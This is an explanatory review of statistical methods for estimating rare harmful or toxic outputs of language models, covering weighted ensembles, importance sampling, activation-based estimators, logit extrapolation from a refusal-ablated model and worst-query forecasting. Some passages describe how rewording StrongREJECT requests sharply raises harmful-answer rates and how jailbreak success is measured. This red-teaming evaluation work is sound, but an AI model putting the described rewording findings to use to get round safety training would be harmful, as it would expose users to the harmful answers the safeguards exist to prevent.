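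That limit can still be large compared with the failure rate. If one of 12 groups holds nearly all the weight, each of its responses has a weight of about 12/14,336, or 8 × 10⁻⁴. One failure that begins like an ordinary story would then add 68 times the true rate (1.24 × 10⁻⁵) to the estimate. Most runs would miss such a failure, as they miss answer B in the two-path example.

The grouping therefore determines the variance. Liu and colleagues show that resampling a group adds

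(W²/n) × V

to the variance, where V measures how much the failure probabilities differ within the group. A good grouping puts responses with similar prospects together. Splitting off a small group that differs in no useful way can nearly double the variance from that pause, because half the places go to responses that carry little weight.

Early in a story, the classifier's score is a poor predictor of how the story will end. Liu and colleagues therefore first group partial responses into 12 clusters by their activations, then switch to the score after 8 or 12 tokens. For harmful requests to larger models, they switch after 96 of 256 tokens.

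### Splitting and twisted sampling

Weighted ensembles are related to multilevel splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million score might take six steps, with one sample in ten passing each. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes the adaptive version. At each level, the program sets a threshold from the current scores, discards the samples below it and copies the rest. It then makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ.

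Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024, uses a learned "twist" function to predict how likely an unfinished response is to end in a failure. The program uses these predictions to decide which responses to copy and which to drop. The ideal twist would give this probability exactly, and the surviving texts would then be distributed like the openings of real failures. But for an empty response that probability is p itself, so computing the ideal twist would already solve the problem. Yang and colleagues add that when the only feedback is whether a response failed, training a twist requires examples of the failure.

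Four of the researchers behind the weighted ensemble published an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sampling in August 2026, but the ensemble tests use the standard version. According to the appendix, Liu and colleagues draw independent, complete responses from the trained proposal and average the weights of the hits. Their results therefore measure how good the learned proposal is and provide little evidence about twisted resampling.

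### Many copies, few ancestors

Copies of one unfinished response share its opening and carry equal weights, so they can make the effective sample size (ESS) look healthy.

Suppose one story opening has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and leads to a toxic ending half the time, and no other opening ever does. The failure rate is then 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. About 70% of runs with 14,336 responses never draw this opening, so they estimate a rate of zero. When a run does draw it, usually once, the program may fill one of its 12 groups with about 1,195 copies of it. Around 600 of those copies become hits with equal weights, so the ESS over hits is about 600 and the implied error is 4%, even though all the hits come from a single draw. The estimate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the true rate.

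Counting ancestors exposes the problem. The program labels every response at the first pause, before any copying, and each copy keeps its original's label. At the end, the program adds up the weight of the hits under each label and applies the ESS formula to those totals. In the example, the result is 1 instead of 600. Labelling at a later pause gives a higher count because copies of the same response have had time to diverge. The count from the first pause is therefore more cautious. Neither count can reveal openings that the run never drew.

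The published results suggest that shared ancestry matters in practice. For the story opening whose rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, 77% of the responses in the best-performing ensemble were hits, or about 11,000 per run. But the estimates varied between runs as much as if each run had found an average of 0.4 independent hits. Naive sampling with the same budget would find an average of 0.18 hits.

Liu and colleagues trace how copying one partial story produces two hits. In the story, a stubborn donkey wants to put its head "out of a hole". After 16 of the 20 tokens, the text scores 6.33, just below the cut-off of 7, and the program copies it. One copy ends "and kick it." and the other "in the wall.", and both score above 8, although they differ only in their last four tokens. Most readers would call neither of them toxic, so copying can also multiply the judge's mistakes.

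### What the toxic-story results are worth

Liu and colleagues measure efficiency by a gain, which is the variance naive sampling would have with the same number of samples, divided by the method's variance across runs. A gain of 2 means that naive sampling would need twice as many samples to be as precise. They report gains for the ensembles but not for the two proposals, so the values for the proposals were calculated by applying the same formula to the published spreads. The last column uses the setting they found most dependable, which groups by final-layer activations averaged over all tokens and switches to the score after eight.

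| Reference rate | Hits in reference | Twisted proposal | Steered proposal | Ensemble, score only | Ensemble, activations then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 23 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 23.6 | 2.5 |
| 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| 9.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 95 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Both proposals did worse than naive sampling on all four openings, partly because training used 10,240 of their 14,336 samples. An evaluator who plans to draw many more samples from a finished proposal might leave the training samples out of the count, which multiplies the gains by 3.5. On the first opening, the gains become 1.6 for the twisted proposal and 2.2, equal to the best ensemble's, for the steered one. On the last opening, both remain far below 1.

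The highest gain in the table is the least believable. Grouping by score appears to be 23.6 times as efficient as naive sampling on the second opening, but its average estimate over 40 runs was 88% too low. Since the method is unbiased, those runs must not have included the rare high estimates that bring the average up to the true rate, which also made the spread look small. The measured variance is also an unbiased estimate that can't be negative, so it is more likely to be far too low than far too high. Gains well below 1 are therefore more trustworthy than gains well above 1.

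The main comparison for the last opening features three other settings or switch points, with gains of 5.6, 40 and 57. Their spreads between runs are much smaller than those of the other 29 settings. If the printed spreads were right, two of their averages would differ by about five standard errors, even though the averages are unbiased. A misprinted exponent would explain this, and spreads ten times larger would put all three gains below 1. The runs may also have missed some high estimates.

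Besides variance, it matters how often a method returns zero. On the first opening, most naive runs would return zero and most of the rest would give estimates nearly six times too high, while the ensemble in the last column rarely returned zero. The ensemble could be far more accurate than naive sampling by quantile log error, even though its gain is only 2.2. The gain also doesn't account for running the judge, which scores unfinished responses at every pause that uses the score.

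The paper's headline errors are too uncertain to show which method is most accurate. For the first opening, the paper reports that the ensembles' average estimates came within 1.0% to 4.3% of the reference, compared with 10.5% for twisted sampling and 34.7% for steering. But the reference is uncertain by 28%, and the best ensembles' averages have a relative standard error of about 25%, so even an unbiased method with that standard error would typically differ from the reference by nearly 40%.

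Errors across the 32 settings in the appendix range from 1% to 468%, and the three featured ensembles are also among the four closest matches. If all 32 had the same spread as the best ones, about three would have errors within 4.3% by chance. An evaluator without a reference couldn't have picked out the three featured ensembles.

Together, the 32 settings show how an unbiased method can produce estimates that are usually too low. Their estimates average 1.22 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly the reference rate, but the median is 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is 38% lower. One setting averaged 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, probably because a single run returned about 2 × 10⁻³.

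The tests of other design choices have the same problem. On the second opening, the average error was 10% with 12 groups and 91% with 16. Reducing the number of responses from 14,336 to 12,048 raised the average error from 10% to 96%. Every version is unbiased, so these differences reflect which runs happened to include large estimates as well as any real change in variance.

### Harmful requests at the same budget

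The tests on StrongREJECT requests are fairer in one respect, because Liu and colleagues used the dependable activation setting for every request instead of choosing a new one each time. They tested six requests on Llama-3.1-8B and six on Qwen2.5-7B, with five runs of 1,024 samples per method. The failure rates ranged from 0.17% to 3.8%, high enough for naive sampling to measure easily.

The proposals barely made failures more common. The steered proposal produced failures less often than the target model did on ten of the 12 requests, and the twisted proposal did so on seven. Neither doubled the failure rate on any request. Each was trained on only 768 samples, which would contain about two failures at a rate of 0.25%.

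On the three Llama requests discussed earlier, naive sampling would typically err by 9%, 7% and 28%. The ensemble's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, and the twisted proposal's were 54%, 79% and 100%. Over all 12 requests, the ensemble's error was below the naive standard error on four. Naive sampling's own error should be below it on about seven, allowing for random error in the references. The ensemble clearly beat the two proposals, but there is no evidence here that it beat naive sampling.

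On all six requests with failure rates below 1%, the ensemble's published spreads are narrower than naive sampling's would be. However, some of them conflict with other figures in the same table. For two of the Qwen requests, the average ESS over five runs is 0.37 and 0.35. A run's ESS is zero if it found no hits and at least 1 otherwise, so at most one of the five runs for each request can have found a hit. The standard deviation across runs would then be at least twice the average estimate, but the printed values are less than half of it.

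### Reusing samples for a broader event

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after a run. Ordinary responses keep their full share of the weight, so the evaluator can rescore the finished responses and add up the weights of the failures again. The new estimate is unbiased for any fixed definition.

When the toxicity cut-off for the story opening discussed earlier was lowered from 5 to 3, the reused steered estimate was 58% too low and the twisted estimate was 61% too low. The ensemble that grouped by activations and then score was within 1.2%. On another opening, where a lower cut-off made the event 19 times as common, the steered estimate was 88% too low and the twisted estimate was 84% too low. The same ensemble setting was within 1%.

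Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how well a reused proposal can do. If the newly included responses make up a share ρ of the broader event's probability, and the old proposal produces them with probability η, then with n samples

(relative standard error)² ≥ (1/n) × (ρ²/η − 1)

When the cut-off falls from 5 to 3, ρ is 0.85. The old proposal would have to produce the newly included stories at least 1.7% of the time to keep the error below 10% with 4,096 samples, but it was trained to produce stories more toxic than those.

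Naive samples can be reused in the same way, and they become more useful as the event becomes more common. In the 19-fold case, 40 naive runs of 14,336 samples would contain about 134 hits and have a combined error of 9%. Much of the ensemble's success in this test comes from reusing samples, which naive sampling also allows.

One of the four tables can't be correct as described. When the cut-off falls from 7 to 6 on one opening, the twisted estimate drops from 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.17 × 10⁻⁵, and the steered estimate drops too. Lowering the cut-off can only add hits, so with the same samples and weights the estimate can't fall. The other tables don't show this problem in the main comparison, and the shortfalls of more than 50% are too large to come from errors in the references.

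### Regenerating parts of finished responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead uses Markov chains that repeatedly pick a random point in a finished response and regenerate everything after it. The chains run at several bias strengths, from weak ones that produce nearly ordinary text to strong ones that heavily favour high-scoring responses. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a statistical technique from chemistry, then combines the samples into an estimate for the unbiased model.

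The approach needs no trained proposal, but it depends on the chains reaching every important kind of failure. In Yang and colleagues' test, it did not find the three rarest tokens. They attribute this to the chain's local changes, which make it hard to discover failures far from the current response. In the two-path example, a chain that has reached answer A can move to answer B only if it cuts the response near its start and happens to write the beginning of B. The score does not favor this move, because A already counts as a failure.

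Each of these estimates used 128,000 responses. Naive sampling with that many would produce, on average, only 0.2 hits for the most common of the three tokens, so the chains did no better than naive sampling usually would. The original experiments couldn't have revealed this weakness, because *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* took its reference values from naive sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that this leaves the rarest scores unchecked.

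## Can a biased estimate be more useful than an unbiased one?

An evaluator usually has only one run, in which an unbiased method often returns zero or a rate that is far too low. A biased method can come closer to the true rate if its estimates vary less, as clipping did in small samples. Some biased methods estimate a failure rate without finding any failures, and others are designed to overestimate it. In tests on language models, biased methods have been fairly good at ranking events by likelihood. But their raw estimates can be wrong by orders of magnitude, and a method that usually overestimates can still give a rate that is far too low for a particular event.

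### Estimating a rate without finding the event

Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input makes a small transformer choose a given token. They used eight kinds of input, including random English words, hexadecimal strings and fragments of Python code. For most combinations of model and input type, they picked 256 target tokens with known rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per estimate, too few for naive sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

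They tested two importance samplers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to measure how much each possible token raises the target's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, and samples the helpful tokens more often. It can miss events that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a target that appears only when the last two input tokens match.

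Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. The walk's probabilities contain an unknown constant, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same samples. This makes the estimate self-normalised, so even this importance sampler has some bias.

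Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can estimate an event's probability without an input that triggers it. It runs the model on n random inputs and saves the activations from which the model computes its logits. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that strongly affects the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations (about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs). The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token.

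QLD's benefit depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. In Wu and Hilton's simplified example, an event that depends equally on both parts takes about 1/√p inputs to detect, or 10,000 when p is 10⁻⁸. If only one part matters, recombining adds nothing and QLD needs about 1/p inputs, the same as naive sampling.

QLD recombines the parts as if they were independent. It first rescales the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose each part is unusually large on one input in 10,000, and the event requires both to be large. QLD would estimate a rate of 10⁻⁸, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if the parts are never large on the same input, to 10⁻⁴, if they always are. More samples can't correct this error. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with a larger budget but levelled off at a worse score than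 the importance samplers.

### Scoring estimates of zero

Wu and Hilton scored each method with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, this is

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate and depends only on the ratio between the true and estimated rates, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Like the quantile log error used by Yang and colleagues, it is infinite for an estimate of zero, because p/p̂ then divides by zero.

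To avoid infinite scores, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b. The constant b turns zeros into small positive numbers, while a and c correct consistent errors in scale. For each method and type of input, they chose the constants that minimised the loss against the true rates. They scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
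|---|---|---|---|
| Best single estimate for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low. On average, both importance samplers beat QLD at every model size. MHIS did best on the larger models, probably because those models respond less linearly to input tokens. A simpler activation method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, barely beat the single estimate.

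Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling fails when no one can find an input that triggers the event. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

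Outside a benchmark, the evaluator doesn't know the true rates and can't fit a, b and c to them. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this correction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse in the original comparison. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD mostly avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

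They added their own activation method, GA-AMLS, which is a form of multilevel splitting. It fits a probability distribution to saved activations, then moves artificial activations in stages towards the region where the model would output the target. The estimate depends heavily on the tails of the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one token with the default distribution, and for 11 tokens with a normal distribution, which has thinner tails.

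To score zeros, Parulekar and Liu introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (u − p)(u + ε)^(−α) du, from u = p to u = p̂

The integral adds up the distance from the true rate over every value between p and p̂, and gives more weight to values near zero. The setting α, unrelated to the blending share in earlier sections, controls how much extra weight they get. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss for a given relative error nearly the same for common and rare events. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

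If the true rate is 10⁻⁷ and α = 2, then ignoring the tiny effect of ε, the penalty is 0.1 + ln 10 − 1 = 1.40 for an estimate of 10⁻⁶ and 10 − ln 10 − 1 = 6.70 for an estimate of 10⁻⁸. At α = 1.5, the formula simplifies to 2(√r + 1/√r − 2), where r is the estimate divided by the true rate, so overestimates and underestimates by the same factor get the same penalty.

| Estimate when the true rate is 10⁻⁷ | Cost at α = 2 | Cost at α = 1.5 |
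|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, ten times too high | 1.40 | 2.96 |
| 10⁻⁸, ten times too low | 6.70 | 2.96 |
| Zero | About 300,000 | About 330 |

The last row uses Parulekar and Liu's values of ε. At α = 2, making ε ten times smaller would increase the penalty for an estimate of zero about tenfold. The importance samplers' scores therefore depend heavily on a constant the researcher chooses.

The next table gives the average losses:

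| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 707 | 84,000 | 540,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 380 | 310,000 | 280,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 47 | 7.9 | 860 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,500 |

Both importance samplers now do worse than QLD. GA-AMLS beats QLD when the loss penalizes errors in both directions equally, but does worse when it penalizes underestimates more. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie at α = 1.5, and QLD again does better at α = 2. Some of the reference rates are uncertain, since a token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in the 2³² inputs used to measure it. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest reference hits, GA-AMLS no longer led consistently at α = 1.5.

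These average losses are also high in absolute terms. Every true rate in the benchmark is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so someone who reported 10⁻⁷ for every token, without running the model, would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, their loss would be at most 16 per token, which is lower than any average in the table. A few extremely bad estimates probably account for much of the methods' losses.

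QLD's estimates still contain useful information, since they beat the best single estimate after Wu and Hilton corrected them. An evaluator could try to learn the correction from events common enough to measure by naive sampling, but it would probably be too small for rarer ones, because QLD overestimates more as events become rarer.

QLD tends to overestimate, but it can also underestimate, so its estimates aren't upper limits. On the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs, its average loss at α = 2 was 14,600. Overestimates can't explain a loss that large, because estimating a rate of 1 for a token whose true rate is 10⁻⁹ gives a loss of only about 20. At least one estimate must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

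### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method published in May 2026, uses a less safe version of the target model but doesn't weight its samples. At every token, it blends the two models' logits:

blended logits = t × (target model's logits) + (1 − t) × (less safe model's logits)

The blend is the less safe model at t = 0 and the target model at t = 1. The evaluator measures the failure rate at values of t where failures are common enough to count but the rate is below 50%, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extends the line to t = 1.

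The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusal direction removed. They took 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, kept those that produced no harmful answer in 100 tries, and split these by whether they produced any in 100,000 tries. The method distinguished the two groups as well as naive sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, but that baseline drew responses directly from the less safe model, without the blending and early handover that Angell and colleagues use.

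The developers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random request from the second. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change it. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, and doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

Extrapolation can greatly magnify random error. Suppose the blended model fails 10% of the time at t = 0.5 and 1% of the time at t = 0.6. A line through these points gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ at t = 1. With 1,000 responses at each point, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The published tests used at most 100 responses per point, though they usually had more than two points. More responses would reduce this error, but not the bias that arises if the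 true relationship is curved. The developers acknowledge that they have only observed the straight-line pattern and that it may not hold elsewhere.

The method can also miss a kind of failure that the less safe model rarely produces. One commenter imagined a target model that calls users "numbskull" once in a million responses and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe model often says "numbskull" but almost never says "buffoon". Blending makes only the first insult more common, so the fitted line gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶ when the true rate of insults is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. As in the two-path example, the method misses the most common kind of failure, and the fit shows no sign of the error.

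### Upper limits by design

Researchers who test automated vehicles have tried to solve this problem by estimating an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved that importance sampling can underestimate the crash rate without the usual checks detecting it. Their proof resembles the two-path example. The event occurs when a quantity is either very high or very low, and the proposal almost never produces the low values. In a two-dimensional simulation, a standard method that found only one of two important regions gave estimates about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was usually below 5%.

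They solve this by estimating the probability of a larger set of situations that includes every crash. This requires an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity. The assumption is that if a traffic situation causes a crash, so does any situation that is at least as extreme in every respect. One safe simulation then shows that every situation that is no more extreme in any respect is also safe. The method counts all remaining situations as crashes.

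A neural network simplifies the boundary of this larger event without excluding any possible crash. The method then finds the most likely situation in each part of the event and samples around each one. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that a poorly trained network makes the upper limit looser but still valid.

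In one test, a simulated vehicle followed a car that sped up and slowed down at random for 60 seconds. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 simulations, taking about 400 seconds, could assess whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸. Naive sampling would take 3.7 months. However, the test only approximately satisfied the monotonicity assumption, and naive sampling found no crashes, so it could not be used to check the limits.

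This assumption seems hard to apply to language models, because responses have no natural order from mild to extreme. Arief and colleagues suggest converting inputs into a representation where the assumption holds. For a language model, the evaluator would have to show that the assumption holds even for kinds of failure no one has seen.

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) guarantees that the error in an estimated crash rate is no more than 1.49 × 10⁻⁴, which is at most 32% of the true rate for the simulated vehicles it tested. The guarantee applies only if the real vehicle behaves like one of the models the evaluator considered in advance.

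*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adapts an empirical Bernstein bound, which is calculated from the samples' average, their variance and the largest value a sample could have. In the two-path example, no hit has a weight above 0.9. Even if the evaluator knew this, the standard version of the bound would give an upper limit of about 0.008 on the failure rate for 1,000 samples. That limit is valid, but 1,000 naive samples with no hits would give a tighter one, 0.003.

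A one-sided guarantee may also limit error in the wrong direction. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting to estimate how often users get round a language model's safety training. Its guarantee limits how far the estimate can rise above the true rate. Like the earlier use of Markov's inequality, it gives a lower limit on the true rate but doesn't rule out a much higher rate.

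### The cost of erring high

An evaluator might prefer to overestimate a failure rate when missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. How far to raise the estimate depends on the penalty. Suppose an evaluator thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶. At α = 2, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the ordinary average, which also gives the correct expected number of failures. At α = 1.5, the best estimate is 10⁻⁷, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

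A strong enough penalty on underestimates can favour a useless method. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. At α = 4, an estimate of a rare event's rate that is too low by a factor of 1.5 is penalised as heavily as a report that the event is certain to happen. A program that always reported certain failure could therefore outscore a fairly accurate estimator, even though its reports would never help anyone choose between two models.

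Loose upper limits also lead evaluators to reject safe models. Suppose an operator requires a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ and accepts a model only if its estimated upper limit is below that threshold. If the method's limits are typically 100 times the true rate, the operator would reject most models with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, although all of them meet the requirement. If the method overestimates more as failures become rarer, as QLD does, a developer who cuts a model's failure rate by a factor of 100 may see little change in the estimate.

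Some researchers still aim for an unbiased estimate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate a vehicle's crash rate, and argue that an unbiased figure is needed to show whether automated vehicles benefit society overall. If a vehicle crashes less often than human drivers but the upper limit on its estimated crash rate is above their rate, a regulator who looked only at the limit would keep the safer vehicle off the road.

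## What happens when estimates for single prompts are combined into a deployment forecast?

An operator usually wants to know how often a model will fail across all the prompts users send, or how risky the worst of those prompts will be. Evaluators can build both forecasts from estimates for single prompts, but errors in those estimates affect the two forecasts differently. Averaging unbiased estimates gives an unbiased result, whereas taking their maximum, their median or the average of their logarithms generally introduces bias.

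Suppose 1,000 prompts each fail with probability 10⁻⁵, and the estimator returns zero in 99% of cases and 10⁻³ in the other 1%. Each estimate is unbiased, since 1% of 10⁻³ is 10⁻⁵. In a typical study, about ten prompts get an estimate of 10⁻³ and the rest get zero.

| Quantity | True value | Typical value from the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 31% |
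| Highest failure rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Median failure rate | 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| Average base-10 log, with zeros raised to 10⁻⁶ | −5 | −5.97 |
| Prompts that fail at least once if users send each 100,000 times | 632 | 10 |

The prompt that appears worst has an estimated failure rate of 10⁻³, a hundred times its true rate of 10⁻⁵. It is no riskier than any other prompt, and the evaluator picked it because its estimate happened to be high. New samples can correct this error because they weren't used to choose the prompt. If the estimate were right, 3,000 naive samples would contain about three failures, but at the true rate they would almost certainly contain none.

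The figure in the last row is far too low for a related reason. The estimates put all the risk in ten prompts, which would fail repeatedly, but the risk is actually spread evenly over 1,000. If users sent each prompt only once, the estimated chance of at least one failure would be about right, at 1%.

Averaging over prompts can also give an accurate forecast when the estimator is nearly always too low on a single prompt. In the two-path example, 99% of runs of 1,000 samples miss answer B and produce an estimate that is a tenth of the true rate. Across 1,000 such prompts, about ten runs would contain B, and the average would be close to the true rate. But this works only if the total number of samples is large enough for B to appear. If the proposal gave B with probability 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵, the million samples would have only a 1% chance of containing B, and the average would almost always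 be a tenth of the true rate.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to forecast what will happen over a much larger number. They call a query's failure probability its elicitation probability, and they forecast three things:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries
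- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n queries once

The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in the upper tail the log of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

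Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have probabilities above 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor again gives an exponent of 2.67 for 10,000 queries, which is a forecast worst probability of about 0.2%, and then 1.78 for 100,000 queries, or about 1.7%.

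To test this on misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They then forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries from as few as 100. Measuring every elicitation probability by repeated sampling would have taken too much compute, so they mostly used proxies. One was the probability that the model would give a particular harmful sentence written in advance. Another was the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Neither requires sampling any responses.

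The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries, was off by an average of 2.4. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell with larger test sets, to about 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 queries. For aggregate risk, the average error was also 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

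Jones and colleagues' method underestimated 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72%. They comment that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. This holds if the method's median estimate is correct, but a method whose average estimate is correct can underestimate in 99% of runs, as in the two-path example.

These errors measure how well the method forecasts the proxy. A model can give the same harmful instructions in many wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence may be orders of magnitude below the probability of a harmful answer. The key-word proxy can be too high, because it is calculated as if the model had already written the start of the sentence. Jones and colleagues say that this proxy applies when attackers can write the beginning of the model's answer.

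A smaller check used real sampling, drawing 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for the key word anywhere in the response. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging, but the check covers fairly common failures. With 100 responses per query, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 1%. Near that limit, noise would also inflate the maximum. If all 10,000 queries failed exactly 1% of the time, the worst would appear to fail 6% or 7% of the time.

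### Replacing the proxy with weighted estimates

Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues do this using their steered proposals. The weighted estimates measure the probability of any answer the judge counts as harmful, rather than the probability of one specific sentence. But they have a lot of sampling error, which the proxies don't have.

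That error matters most for a method that relies on the highest values. In the two-point forecast above, suppose noise raised the estimate for the riskiest 0.1% of queries from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The forecast for 100,000 queries would then rise from 1.7% to 60%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect, but the ten highest estimates are also the ones most likely to be too high. Re-estimating those ten queries with new samples would remove the upward bias, but it would not recover a risky query whose first estimate was zero.

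To get a large set of queries, Angell and colleagues asked the model Grok-3 to reword the StrongREJECT requests without trying to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests with 25 rewordings each, or 7,725 in total. The estimated failure probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewordings gave these estimates:

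| Model | Original request | Highest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording. With the estimator from the 1,000-prompt example, 22% of requests would have at least one rewording with an estimate of 10⁻³, even if wording made no difference.

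However, noise in the highest estimate can't explain shifts this large. If all 25 rewordings had the same true rate, Markov's inequality implies that the highest estimate would exceed 500 times that rate less than 5% of the time. For Phi-4 on the xenophobia request, the shared rate would then have to be at least 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 400 times the estimate for the original wording. So either the wording matters a great deal or the original estimate was far too low.

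Wording does affect how often models give harmful answers. When Angell and colleagues replaced the original requests with the highest-scoring rewordings and sampled naively, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100 tries rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, similar to the earlier result for Llama-3.1-8B.

An evaluator who wants one estimate for a request could average the estimates for its rewordings. This average remains unbiased for users who word the request as Grok-3 does. On the xenophobia request, Phi-4's estimate for one of the 25 rewordings is 0.19, so its average is at least 0.19/25, or about 0.8%, even if the other 24 estimates are zero.

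### Testing the forecast on held-out queries

Angell and colleagues then split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to forecast the worst-query risk of the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an estimated risk of at most τ, the forecast chance that n new queries include one above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the evaluation queries are above τ, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues found that these forecasts matched the held-out queries well at several thresholds.

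This is a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The formula doesn't extend the tail, so it gives zero probability to any risk above the highest in the evaluation set. The held-out queries were also probably all rewordings of requests that appear in the evaluation set. A random split puts about seven or eight of each request's 25 rewordings there, and the chance that any of the 309 requests is missing from it is about 4%. Keeping all of a request's rewordings on the same side of the split would show whether the forecast works on new subjects as well as new wordings.

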